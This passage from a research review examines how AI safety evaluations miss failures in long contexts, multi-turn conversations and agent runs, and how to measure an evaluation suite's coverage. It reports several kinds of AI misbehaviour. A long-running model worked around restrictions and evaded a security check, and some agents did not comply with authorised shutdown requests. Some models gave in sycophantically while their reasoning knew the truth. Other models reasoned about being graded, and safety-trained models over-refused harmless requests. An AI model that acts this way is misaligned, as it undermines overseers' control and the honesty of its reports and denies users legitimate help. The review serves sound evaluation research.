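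In the same control at 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b found only 75 per cent of the harmless aims that were stated in full, down from 95 per cent without filler. It gave a safe response to 99 per cent of the stated harmful requests at this length, but it may have missed some of those requests rather than refused them.

### More reasoning and more safety training

The amount of reasoning before an answer made a large difference in long contexts. For GPT-oss-120b, Fu and colleagues report the following shares of safe responses to inferred aims:

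| Reasoning effort | No filler | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

On short inputs, high effort was hardly better than medium. A developer who tested only those inputs could reasonably choose medium effort to save money and would miss the 23-point gap at 64,000 tokens. In a separate analysis of GPT-oss-20b's reasoning, the most common failure at low effort was combining the pieces without recognising the result as harmful. This failure was much rarer at higher effort, which suggests that the extra reasoning helped the model recognise the harm, though other effects may have contributed.

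Additional safety training also helped, but it made the models less selective about what they refused. Fu and colleagues tested SafePATH and STAR-1, two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that other groups had trained to be safer. They measured refusals of harmless requests with XSTest, the benchmark of questions that only sound dangerous.

| Model | Safe responses, stated requests | Safe responses, inferred aims | Refusals of harmless XSTest requests |
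|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72% | 34% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH version | 100% | 82% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 version | 100% | 55% | 36.4% |

Both versions look perfectly safe when judged only on stated requests. When the aim must be inferred, their scores differ by 27 points and neither is close to perfect. They also refuse about 40 per cent of the harmless requests, so part of their improvement may come from refusing more of everything. These are small models, and a larger one might learn the distinction with fewer mistakes.

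Training on short examples may be part of the problem. *LongSafety* (2024) introduces a set of long training examples for safety and tests whether developers need them. Combining ordinary short safety examples with general long-context training did not make models safe on long inputs. Training on the long safety examples improved safety on both long and short inputs. The models are now old, and developers have since changed their methods, but the result contradicts the assumption that a model that is safe on short inputs and can handle long ones will automatically be safe on both.

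### Refusals by the model and by a filter

In a deployed system, the model can refuse, and the provider may also run a separate filter that blocks requests or answers. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tasks that could serve attackers as well as defenders, tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 tasks in three phases: analysing a program, demonstrating a flaw and exploiting it. In one condition the model started each phase with an empty context, and in the other it kept the context from earlier phases. The combined total of model refusals and filter blocks hardly changed when the context grew.

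There were 44 refusals with fresh contexts and 41 with carried ones, all in the last two phases. The filter accounted for 43 of the refusals with fresh contexts and 35 with carried ones, while the model itself refused once and six times, respectively. These numbers are too small to show a clear trend, but the total number of refusals can stay about the same while the model's share changes.

The carried context was the agent's own earlier work on the same task, which makes the comparison a better guide to actual use than padding with random tokens would be. But that context also shortened the average exploit phase from 15.2 turns to 5.3, so the comparison is a poorer test of the effect of length alone.

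Filters can produce most of a system's refusals, so their performance on long inputs matters too. *LongGuard* (2026) covers 15 guard models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. As inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe inputs they detected fell by an average of 50 percentage points. Their accuracy on safe inputs fell by only about 1 point, so the main effect of length was that they missed unsafe material they would have caught in a short text.

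To find out why, the researchers compared two ways of lengthening an input. Adding harmless text reduced detection from 76 to 25 per cent. Repeating the unsafe text, which keeps its share of the input high, reduced detection only from about 85 to 68 per cent. They conclude that most of the loss comes from dilution, the unsafe text's smaller share of the input, and the rest from length itself. Repetition also gives the guard model more chances to notice the same material, so the comparison may overstate the role of dilution.

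A provider could reduce dilution by checking each message or passage separately. That should help with a request stated in one place, but an aim spread across several passages could go undetected because no single passage would contain all of it.

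## What do long conversations and agent runs reveal that short tests miss?

When researchers pad a prompt, they fix the whole context before the model writes anything. In a conversation, the model's first reply becomes part of the input for its second, and the user's next message depends on what the model said. An agent's environment also reacts to what the agent does. If a command fails, the agent reads the error and must decide how to respond. Two models that start from the same prompt can therefore have very different contexts by the twentieth turn, partly because of their own earlier choices.

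Some misconduct is visible only across a series of messages. In one of Petrova and Burden's scenarios, a user asks for ordinary advice about passwords and gradually moves towards breaking into somebody else's account. The model passes if it recognises where the questions are leading and stops helping. Neither the first question nor the last can test this alone, because the first is too easy and the last tests only ordinary refusal.

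### Three ways to build a long test

In real use a model writes its own history, so a realistic test should let it do the same. But then every model has a different history, which makes models harder to compare. Each of the common methods gives up something:

| Method | Who wrote the model's earlier replies | Does anything react to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | The tested model | Yes, at every turn |
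| Prefilled history | The tester or another model | Not before the tested reply |
| Replay of real records | Usually an earlier model in real use | Not in the basic version |

With a simulated user, a second language model plays the person and continues the conversation for a set number of turns. The result depends on both models, and a more skilful or more stubborn simulated user can make the tested model look worse. Cost also rises quickly with the number of turns, because the tested model processes the whole history again at each turn unless the provider reuses earlier computation. If each exchange adds 300 tokens, a 25-turn conversation ends with a context of only 7,500 tokens, but without that reuse the model processes 97,500 tokens in total.

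Most of the conversation studies below likewise have many turns but few tokens, so they say little about contexts of 100,000 tokens.

### Giving in to a persistent user

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests models against a simulated user who never concedes. The tested model first answers a question that contains a false assumption or a stereotype. The simulated user then objects in one sentence per turn, with a new argument each time, until the model gives in or the conversation reaches 25 turns. A judge model records a "collapse" only if the tested model asserts the false claim as a general truth in its own voice. The table shows how often four commercial models had collapsed by a given turn, as a percentage of the 100 questions of each type.

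| Model | False fact, turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 54 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 46 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

A five-turn test would have given GPT-5.6 Terra a perfect score on stereotypes, 9 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, but by turn 25 the two models were one point apart.

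These percentages are cumulative, so they can only rise. To tell whether models became easier to persuade, we need the collapse rate on questions where they had not yet collapsed. On false facts, GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed on 25 of 100 questions in the first five turns and on 20 of the remaining 75 in the next five. In the later blocks of five turns, it collapsed on 8 of 55, 5 of 47 and 7 of 42. The risk per block therefore didn't grow, and much of the cumulative rise came from giving the user more attempts. However, the remaining questions were probably those on which the model was hardest to persuade, which could hide a real weakening in its resistance.

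The first-turn figures partly reflect gaps in the models' knowledge. Depending on the model, the first answer already lacked the correct position on 2 to 8 of the 100 false-fact questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the tested models, though a human annotator agreed with 88 per cent of its verdicts in a sample of 100 turns.

Few real users would argue for 24 turns, so the table shows what persistent users can achieve, not how often models give in during ordinary use. The models collapsed substantially less often when Tang and colleagues replaced the adaptive user with prewritten scripts, which shows that the user's reactions matter.

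In most of these failures, the model seems to have the correct position but not act on it. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses they analysed. In one conversation about how traffic lights detect cars, DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with the user even though its reasoning had identified doing so as a lie.

Shorter conversations also reveal sycophancy that single prompts miss. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of five models on medical questions, found sycophantic answers in 2.53 per cent of single-turn trials and 6.99 per cent of multi-turn ones. But one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1 per cent in both. In *FIGS* (2026), a test with five user turns, only 6 per cent of the sycophancy failures that the judge cited were in the model's first reply, compared with the 20 per cent expected from an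 even spread. The simulated users apply more pressure and reveal more about themselves as the conversation goes on, so the later messages are harder to handle, which may explain some of the difference.

A model may drift little during a conversation because it gave in at the start. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes 300 five-turn conversations in which a judge rated the model's opinion at every turn. Models drifted towards the user in 51.0 per cent of conversations when the user asked for their opinion directly, and in 36.3 per cent when the user approached it indirectly. Yet the indirect approach produced more sycophancy overall, because models often conceded the user's arguments in their first reply, a failure that a single-turn test could have caught.

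Petrova and Burden's benchmark clearly separates models. The 24 models tested averaged between 2.92 and 4.66 on a five-point scale, and the weakest category was avoiding and resisting manipulation, with an average of 3.52. But the benchmark has no single-turn versions of its scenarios and doesn't vary the number of turns, so it can't show how much of a low score comes from the conversation and how much from the difficulty of the situation.

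### Drift when nobody is arguing

A model's manner can also change when the user isn't trying to win an argument. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They recorded each model's internal activity while it played hundreds of characters, such as a poet, a ghost or a consultant, then subtracted the average for these characters from the average for the model's normal helpful manner. The difference is a direction called the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual persona.

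Three other models took turns playing the user. They held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each tested model on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near their usual persona in coding and writing conversations, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users, so the quirks of one simulated user can't explain it.

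The latest user message explained most of the variation in a reply's position on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but little of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). The number of accumulated turns may matter less than the kind of message that a long, emotional conversation eventually produces. If so, a short test could reproduce much of the drift, as long as its designers knew which messages to include. Sending the same messages without the earlier conversation would test this directly.

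Moving away from the usual persona isn't harmful in itself. Lu and colleagues note that an angel and a demon are about equally far from it. In a two-turn experiment, they had Qwen play a role and then asked it a harmful question. The further its first reply was from the usual persona, the more often it answered harmfully, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Keeping internal activity within its normal range also reduced harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60 per cent, without hurting performance on four ability tests. This is better evidence than the correlation that distance from the persona affects harmful behaviour. The evidence linking drift over 15 turns to harm comes mainly from case studies, including one in which Llama ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

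### Where more turns made little difference

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its safeguards "can be less reliable in long interactions". Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, quote this and ask whether length itself is the cause. They put 999 yes-or-no questions to three small models, either alone or as the last turn of a conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns were procedural confirmations, talk about a related subject, talk about invented things, or attempts to push the model towards the wrong answer. The models could also answer that they didn't know.

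Extra turns were mostly neutral or helpful. The worrying exception was that, after misleading turns, Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate and less likely to say "I don't know" as the conversation grew. The fitted effect on accuracy is −0.015 log-odds per turn, so 20 added turns cut the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by about a quarter (e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74).

Phi-4-mini, by contrast, became more willing to say it didn't know after misleading turns, and its accuracy rose slightly with length. DeepSeek-7B's gains may have come mainly from the added turns helping it understand what kind of answer to give, since it answered only 14 per cent of the questions correctly when it saw them alone, which is much worse than guessing.

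Models also kept following instructions fairly consistently in moderately long chats. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a standing instruction, such as always answering in exactly three bullet points, and didn't repeat it as the conversation continued. On average, the models completed the current request and obeyed the instruction 90.9 per cent of the time at turn 3 and 90.0 per cent at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined most, from 64 to 54 per cent. Each model was tested 25 times at each depth, so a 10-point drop is only two or three answers. Gemini's figures also need caution because 25 pass-or-fail results can't produce a score of 54 per cent.

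When a model failed to follow an instruction, Zhu and Yuan went back to the same point in the conversation and asked it to state the instruction. Models could do so in 70 of 79 failures, so they could usually still access the instruction but didn't follow it. A test that only asked models to recall their instructions would have missed these failures.

The researchers then tested the six other models on conversations of up to 50 turns, using instructions about numbers, format and logic. Compliance was 94.4 per cent at turn 12, 95.8 at turn 30 and 90.3 at turn 50. With 72 tests at each depth, the drop from turn 12 to turn 50 amounts to three answers. For numerical instructions at turn 50, the models could always recall the rule but followed it only 79 per cent of the time. All five failures involved counting something within the reply. Models can find counting hard in short conversations too,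 and these failures reflect limited ability more than a declining tendency to follow the instruction.

Neither study finds that every added turn makes a model worse. But their conversations consist of brief, low-stakes exchanges, and an agent that works for hours takes far more steps and reads far more text.

### Interrupting recorded agent runs

Full agent runs are expensive. *Transect* (2026) points out that testers can therefore afford few repetitions, which leaves their results exposed to chance. Testers can avoid much of this cost by cutting a recorded run at any point and asking a model for only the next step.

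Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, used this method to test whether agents stop when an authorised operator tells them to. They inserted six different stop requests at ten points in each of 150 recorded runs, which gave 63,000 tests across seven models. The runs came from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine.

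Models usually stopped. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The effect of position depended on the benchmark:

- On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a run to 1.2 per cent near the end.
- On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent near the end. For Qwen 3.8 27B, it fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent between the start and the end.

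The models' stated reasons help explain the difference. Late in SWE-bench runs, they more often said the task was nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen called the request suspicious less often as the run went on. These reasons may not reveal the real cause, but they suggest that the situation when the request arrives matters more than the amount of text before it. A test that interrupted agents only at the start would have underestimated late non-compliance on SWE-bench and greatly overestimated Qwen's on Terminal-Bench.

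Biyani and colleagues measured position as a share of the recorded run, so the results don't show what happens at a given number of tokens. The recording could also come from a different model than the one being tested. An agent may be more willing to abandon work it didn't do, or it may notice that the work isn't its own.

### What OpenAI's long-running model did in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the clearest case outside a laboratory test. It involved a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff access and monitored the model's work. OpenAI paused access after the model took unwanted actions that the existing pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

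The new model differed from earlier ones mainly in its persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction, while the new one often kept looking for a way around it. In one run, it had two conflicting instructions about where to publish its results. It followed the wrong one and spent about an hour finding a way past a restriction. A ten-minute test would have ended before the model broke any rule.

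OpenAI had also focused its controls on single actions. In another run, the model took a series of steps that could each look acceptable but together evaded a security check. The model stated this purpose openly in both its reasoning and its messages to the user, so a reader of the whole run could have seen what it was doing.

The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. After it trained the new model to remember them, the model kept to them for longer. This suggests that some of the apparent misconduct came from forgetting instructions. Forgetting doesn't explain all of it, because a model that deliberately works around a control knows the control exists.

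OpenAI used the incidents to write new tests, and reports that better results on them were associated with safer behaviour in use. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it, and gave users more ways to inspect what the model was doing. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. Several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

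This account shows that a leading developer's test suite missed real failures in long runs. But it gives no failure rates and doesn't compare short and long runs of the same task, so it's unclear how much of the problem came from length. OpenAI also changed the training, the tests and the monitoring together, so we can't say how much each contributed. Replaying known incidents is a better test for repeats of those incidents than for new ones. OpenAI concludes that no fixed suite can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers need to combine testing with limited release and the ability to pause.

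### Replaying conversations before release

A developer can also use replay to estimate how often a new model will misbehave before releasing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced such a method in June, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues detail it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one after a user message and let the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks that reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which the researchers check after release by repeating the measurement on real traffic.

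The analysis covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The forecasts were tested on kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts, predicted it in 7. But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous release. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but real traffic had 35.2, about 21 times as many.

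Most of the large errors came from technical differences between the replay and the real product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers also checked how much it mattered which model had written the earlier replies, by having GPT-5.4 continue both its own conversations and GPT-5.2's. For these two similar models in ordinary chats, the source of the earlier replies mattered only moderately.

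That result may not extend to long agent runs. The ChatGPT sample excludes conversations with attached files, business accounts, programmers' direct access to the models, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This probably removes many of the longest inputs. Replay also regenerates only one reply, so a new model's mistakes can't build on each other. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

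Agent runs are also harder to test because the new model may call a tool in a way the old one never did. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI staff. They asked another model to pick the real run from a pair containing one real run and one imitation. It chose the imitation 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had no extra information. This rose to 49.5 per cent when the imitator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. If the two were indistinguishable, the expected figure would be 50 per cent.

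### Models can sometimes recognise a history they did not write

Prefilled histories and replay both attribute text to a model that the model didn't write. If the model detects this, it may behave differently than it would after its own earlier actions. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless preferences, such as indie games versus blockbusters. They selected questions that a model always answered the same way, then inserted text under the model's name that argued for the opposite answer. The text was a piece of reasoning, the start of a reply or a complete earlier turn.

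When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 afterwards whether someone else had inserted any of its earlier text, it correctly answered yes in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of insertion. It never wrongly flagged its own text. Under the most helpful questioning the researchers tried, it detected 95 per cent of the inserted reasoning.

In 28 per cent of cases with a fabricated earlier turn, the model returned to its own preference without identifying the insertion. In 4 per cent, it identified the insertion but still followed it. Asking a model whether the text is its own therefore doesn't measure how much the insertion affects its behaviour.

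The problem is more serious in tests that give a model a history of severe misconduct and check whether it continues. In one such test, Opus 4.5 said 88 per cent of the histories were not its own. There was no control, because the researchers had no examples of severe misconduct that the model had really produced, and a model that denies all bad behaviour would get the same result. But if Opus 4.5 does recognise the histories as foreign, its refusal to continue is weak evidence that it would stop misconduct it had started itself.

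Wang and colleagues also found that models often relied on superficial cues. Their testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, which Opus 4.5 cited as evidence, and removing the tags changed the results substantially. On SWE-bench runs, Claude Opus 4.6 said that almost nothing was its own, including most of the successful work it had done. When the researchers only asked models to continue an altered conversation, the models almost never commented on the alteration, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. But the preference experiment shows that a lack of comment doesn't prove the insertion had no effect.

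### Are long tests easier to recognise than short ones?

A model may also recognise that the whole situation is a test. OpenAI says such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues used three measures, and the table shows the two that suit every kind of test. For the first, they gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For the second, they counted how often GPT-5.2's own reasoning mentioned how somebody might check or grade it. The third, how often the reasoning explicitly stated that the model was in an alignment test, was zero for all four benchmarks in the table.

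| Material | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| AIME (mathematics questions) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.9% | 0.8% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| SWE-bench (public coding tasks) | 100% | 29.1% |

Neither short nor long tests did better on the first measure, because the copy recognised nearly all of both, mostly from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations looked almost exactly as natural as real ones, which is the best argument for the method.

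The second measure does differ. GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight at least ten times as often in the agent tasks as in the question-and-answer tests. Length may contribute, since a longer run gives such reasoning more chances to appear at least once. But the coding tasks differ in other ways too. For example, they usually involve automatic checks on the finished code, which give a model a practical reason to consider how its work will be graded.

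How recognisable a test is seems to depend more on where its material comes from than on how long it is. Biyani and colleagues had other models judge their shutdown tests. The judges found tests based on real developers' sessions significantly less recognisable than tests based on benchmarks, though both kinds contained extended agent work. *Trilemma* (2026) simulates an office where several agents exchange messages on behalf of invented employees. In 140 of 350 cases, a judge found signs that the agent suspected a test.

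A long test can also gradually reveal that it is a test. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes an evaluator who put one scenario after another to the same simulated character in a single conversation. The character grew more suspicious and eventually guessed that the evaluator was comparing its advice across scenarios. Each scenario ran only once per character, so this is an anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible. A simulated user who objects 24 times without being persuaded may raise the same suspicion.

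None of these comparisons changes the length of a test while keeping its source and style the same. A tester could do this with recorded developer sessions by cutting the same session at several points, inserting the same request at each, and checking whether a detector classifies each resulting transcript as a test.

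## How can the coverage of an evaluation suite be measured?

Nobody can test every behaviour at every input length, at every position and with every kind of surrounding text, so every suite leaves something out. Coverage measures try to put a number on how much a suite reaches. They differ mainly in what they count:

| Measure | What it counts | When something counts as covered |
|---|---|---|
| Grid coverage | Combinations of categories that people have chosen, such as behaviour and length | At least one test has that combination |
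| Concept coverage | Features that a tool extracts from a model's internal activity | The tests activate the feature |
| Effective dimensionality | Independent ways in which models' scores differ | Not applicable (the result is a count, not a share) |
| Neuron coverage | Neurons in the network | At least one test pushes the neuron past a threshold |

A suite can score high on one of these measures and low on another, and on most of them a suite with no long inputs can still score high.

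### Filled cells in a grid

The simplest measure lists behaviours as rows and test conditions as columns:

grid coverage = cells with at least one test / all cells

Suppose a suite tests ten behaviours, and its developer divides input length into five bands. Combining each behaviour with each band gives a grid of 50 cells. If every test falls in the shortest band, the suite covers all ten behaviours (100 per cent) but only ten of the 50 cells (20 per cent). Only the second figure shows that long inputs are missing, because the grid includes length.

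An audit of security benchmarks shows how much depends on the denominator. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, sorted published attacks on language models into a list of 507 entries. They then placed the entries in a grid of four attackers' aims and six kinds of defence that an attack can get around. HarmBench and two benchmarks of attacks on agents together reach six of the 24 cells. Those six cells hold 409 of the 507 entries, because researchers have published most on the same few kinds of attack. The benchmarks reach two of the six cells only in part, which gives four possible answers:

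| | Share of cells | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Counting partly covered cells | 25% | 81% |
| Leaving them out | 17% | 55% |

One of the six covered cells contains no entries, although two of the benchmarks test it. Including this cell raises the share of cells covered by 4 percentage points but doesn't change the share of entries covered.

Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, because the number of entries reflects how much researchers have written about an attack rather than how dangerous it is. That is reasonable, but counting cells treats them all as equally important, and the total depends on how the designers divide the grid. Dividing it more finely can raise the percentage as well as lower it, although Iyer and colleagues maintain that it can only lower it. For example, the benchmarks cover four of the six cells in the row for attacks that produce harmful text. If the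 designers split that row in two, and the benchmarks covered the same four columns in both halves, coverage would rise from 6 of 24 cells (25 per cent) to 10 of 30 (33 per cent).

The list of empty cells is more useful than the percentage. None of the audited benchmarks covers attacks that aim to slow a service down or run up its costs, and that gap remains however the rest of the grid is divided. Similarly, "no tests above 32,000 tokens" is more informative than "20 per cent coverage".

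A developer can also weight each cell by how often it occurs in use, counting either requests or tokens. The two counts can give very different coverage figures for the same suite of short tests.

Grids also grow quickly. Adding three positions and four kinds of surrounding text to the 50 cells makes 600. Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values to occur together in at least one test. For this grid, 50 well-chosen tests are enough. But pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions at once. MiMo-v2-Flash, for example, failed most of Zhang and colleagues' problems when they were placed in the middle of 64,000 tokens of worked solutions, but did much better when they were at the end, in a shorter context or among unrelated prose.

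A cell can record partial coverage. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) rates 15 agent benchmarks on six aspects of evaluation. A benchmark gets 0 if it ignores an aspect, 1 if its tasks involve the aspect without measuring it separately, and 2 if it scores the aspect directly. None of the 15 got a 2 for efficiency. Mazaheri and Mazaheri assigned the ratings without independent raters, and their taxonomy has no category for input length.

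The scale would suit length well, though, because it would separate benchmarks that a yes-or-no grid would treat as equal. A coding benchmark with runs of up to 200,000 tokens and a single overall success rate would get a 1 for long inputs, while ATLAS, which gives a score for each length, would get a 2.

### Concepts inside the model

A grid contains only the categories that its designers thought of. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) take the categories from the model instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network trained to reconstruct the activations at one layer (the numbers the model computes there for each token) as a combination of features. The autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, and its training penalises it for using many at once. Many features then respond to something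 that people can name. A language model labels each feature after reading texts that activate it strongly, and the researchers call the labelled features concepts.

To measure coverage, they first calculate how active a concept c is in one test item x, averaged over the item's tokens:

s(c, x) = sum of c's activation over all tokens in x / number of tokens in x

They then add these averages over all items in a benchmark and compare the total with that of a typical concept:

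coverage of c = total of s(c, x) over all items / mean of the same total over all concepts

A value of 1 means that the benchmark activates the concept as much as it activates the average concept. The researchers take the mean of these values over a suite's benchmarks and call a concept missing if the mean is below e^(−5), or about 0.007.

The main results come from Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. The suite missed 314 concepts, about 1 per cent of the total. Individually, all but one of the benchmarks missed at least 30 per cent. English football was among the best-covered concepts. The missing concepts included some about the assistant's conduct, such as explaining its limitations and saying why it needs more information. Keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role-play was one of the least covered.

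Some of the gaps are easy to confirm. The method flagged the Arab Spring and the Cuban missile crisis as topics missing from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the researchers searched the benchmark and found no questions on either. For SWE-bench, the method flagged compilers and computer security, and none of the benchmark's 12 software projects is a compiler or a security tool.

Finding that a suite lacks a topic does not show that a model fails on it. The researchers tried once to confirm a failure, starting from a concept for foreign names on which the small model Qwen3-4B scored badly. They wrote a logic problem, which the model answered correctly in eight of ten runs when the characters were unnamed and in three of ten when they were called Omar and Mahmoud. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time even if the names had no effect.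 The concept was also chosen because of poor scores on existing tests, so the experiment does not show that a gap in coverage had hidden a failure.

The measure is poorly suited to detecting that a suite lacks long inputs. The activations come from the benchmark items, most of which are short. An item in WinoGrande is a sentence or two, and one in GSM8K is a few lines. Bohacek and colleagues then average over tokens, deliberately removing length from the result so that long items do not dominate the statistics.

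It can even make longer tests look worse. Suppose a concept has an activation of 5 on ten tokens of a 100-token request and 0 on the rest, and that its average of 0.5 gives it a coverage of 1. Now put every request in the benchmark at the end of 100,000 tokens of text that never activates the concept. The average falls to 50/100,100, or 0.0005. The added text activates other concepts, so the mean over all concepts should stay roughly the same, and coverage falls to about 0.001. The concept would now count as missing, although every item still contains the whole request.

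A developer could avoid this by running the analysis separately for each length band and recording each concept's highest activation in each item. That would show which concepts the suite tests only in short contexts. The method would still miss concepts that the autoencoder has not learned. If long contexts produce internal states that short ones do not, an autoencoder trained only on short texts may have no feature for those states.

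### Independent directions in the scores

A suite can contain many benchmarks that all measure much the same thing. Effective dimensionality estimates how many independent things they measure, using only the scores. Testers run k benchmarks on many models and calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks, which gives a table of k rows and k columns. The eigenvalues of this table, written λ, describe how much of the variation between models lies along each of k independent directions. They always add up to k. The measure is:

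effective dimensionality = k² / sum of λ²

Suppose the correlation matrix for four benchmarks has eigenvalues of 2.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Their sum squared is 16 and their squares add up to 8.58, so the result is 16/8.58, or about 1.9. The suite gives four scores per model, but the scores vary as if there were only about two. If the four benchmarks were uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 and the result would be 4. If they ranked and spaced the models identically, the eigenvalues would be 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the result would be 1.

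The same quantity can be written without eigenvalues:

effective dimensionality = k / (1 + (k − 1) × q)

Here q is the average squared correlation between two different benchmarks. In the example it is 0.38, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62. As k grows, the result approaches 1/q, or about 2.6, and adding more benchmarks this closely correlated can never raise it above that limit.

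Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, applied the measure to three sets of results, first for all models and then for the half with the highest average scores.

| Source of scores | Benchmarks | All models | Top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| The same, with six older benchmarks | 12 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

The range for leading models is therefore 2.9 to 4.8, where "leading" means the top half of each set, not the best models available. LiveBench's top half contains only 19 models. A more varied collection from the research organisation Epoch AI, with 31 benchmarks and 49 frontier models, gave 7.1.

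Selecting models by their average score could explain the increase in the top half, even if the benchmarks don't measure more things in better models. This selection lowers the correlations by itself, because a model with a weak result on one benchmark needs strong results on others to get into the group. In the Epoch AI data, the value instead fell to 5.7 among the stronger models.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found an even larger effect of the choice of models. Scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark had a correlation of about 0.5 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to differences in model size. Effective dimensionality therefore depends on both the suite and the set of models, and developers need to recalculate it as models change.

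Sha and Zhao also found that the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard behave like 1.7 independent ones. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, are almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.96. The researchers then applied the same ratio to single test items, using a table of which models passed which items. The number of advertised categories was a poor guide to a benchmark's effective dimensionality. A benchmark for calling software functions has 20 categories and an effective dimensionality of 1.5, while BigCodeBench has one category, practical programming, and an effective dimensionality of 29.

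Most of that 29 comes from chance and the use of pass-or-fail data, which roughly doubles the value, rather than from real breadth. When the researchers compared BigCodeBench with shuffled data, only eight or nine directions stood out. They therefore treat effective dimensionality as an upper bound for a given set of models and use it mainly to spot redundant tests.

Noise raises the value because random scores are uncorrelated, and the formula counts uncorrelated scores as new directions. If passes and failures were completely random, T items and N models would give a value of about TN/(T + N). For the 500 items and 134 agents of SWE-bench Verified, this is 106, while the measured value is 7.9. A high value can therefore come from poor measurement, especially for long inputs, because long tests are expensive and often have few items. Noise in a long test lowers its correlation with the short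 version, which makes length look like an additional dimension even if length has no effect.

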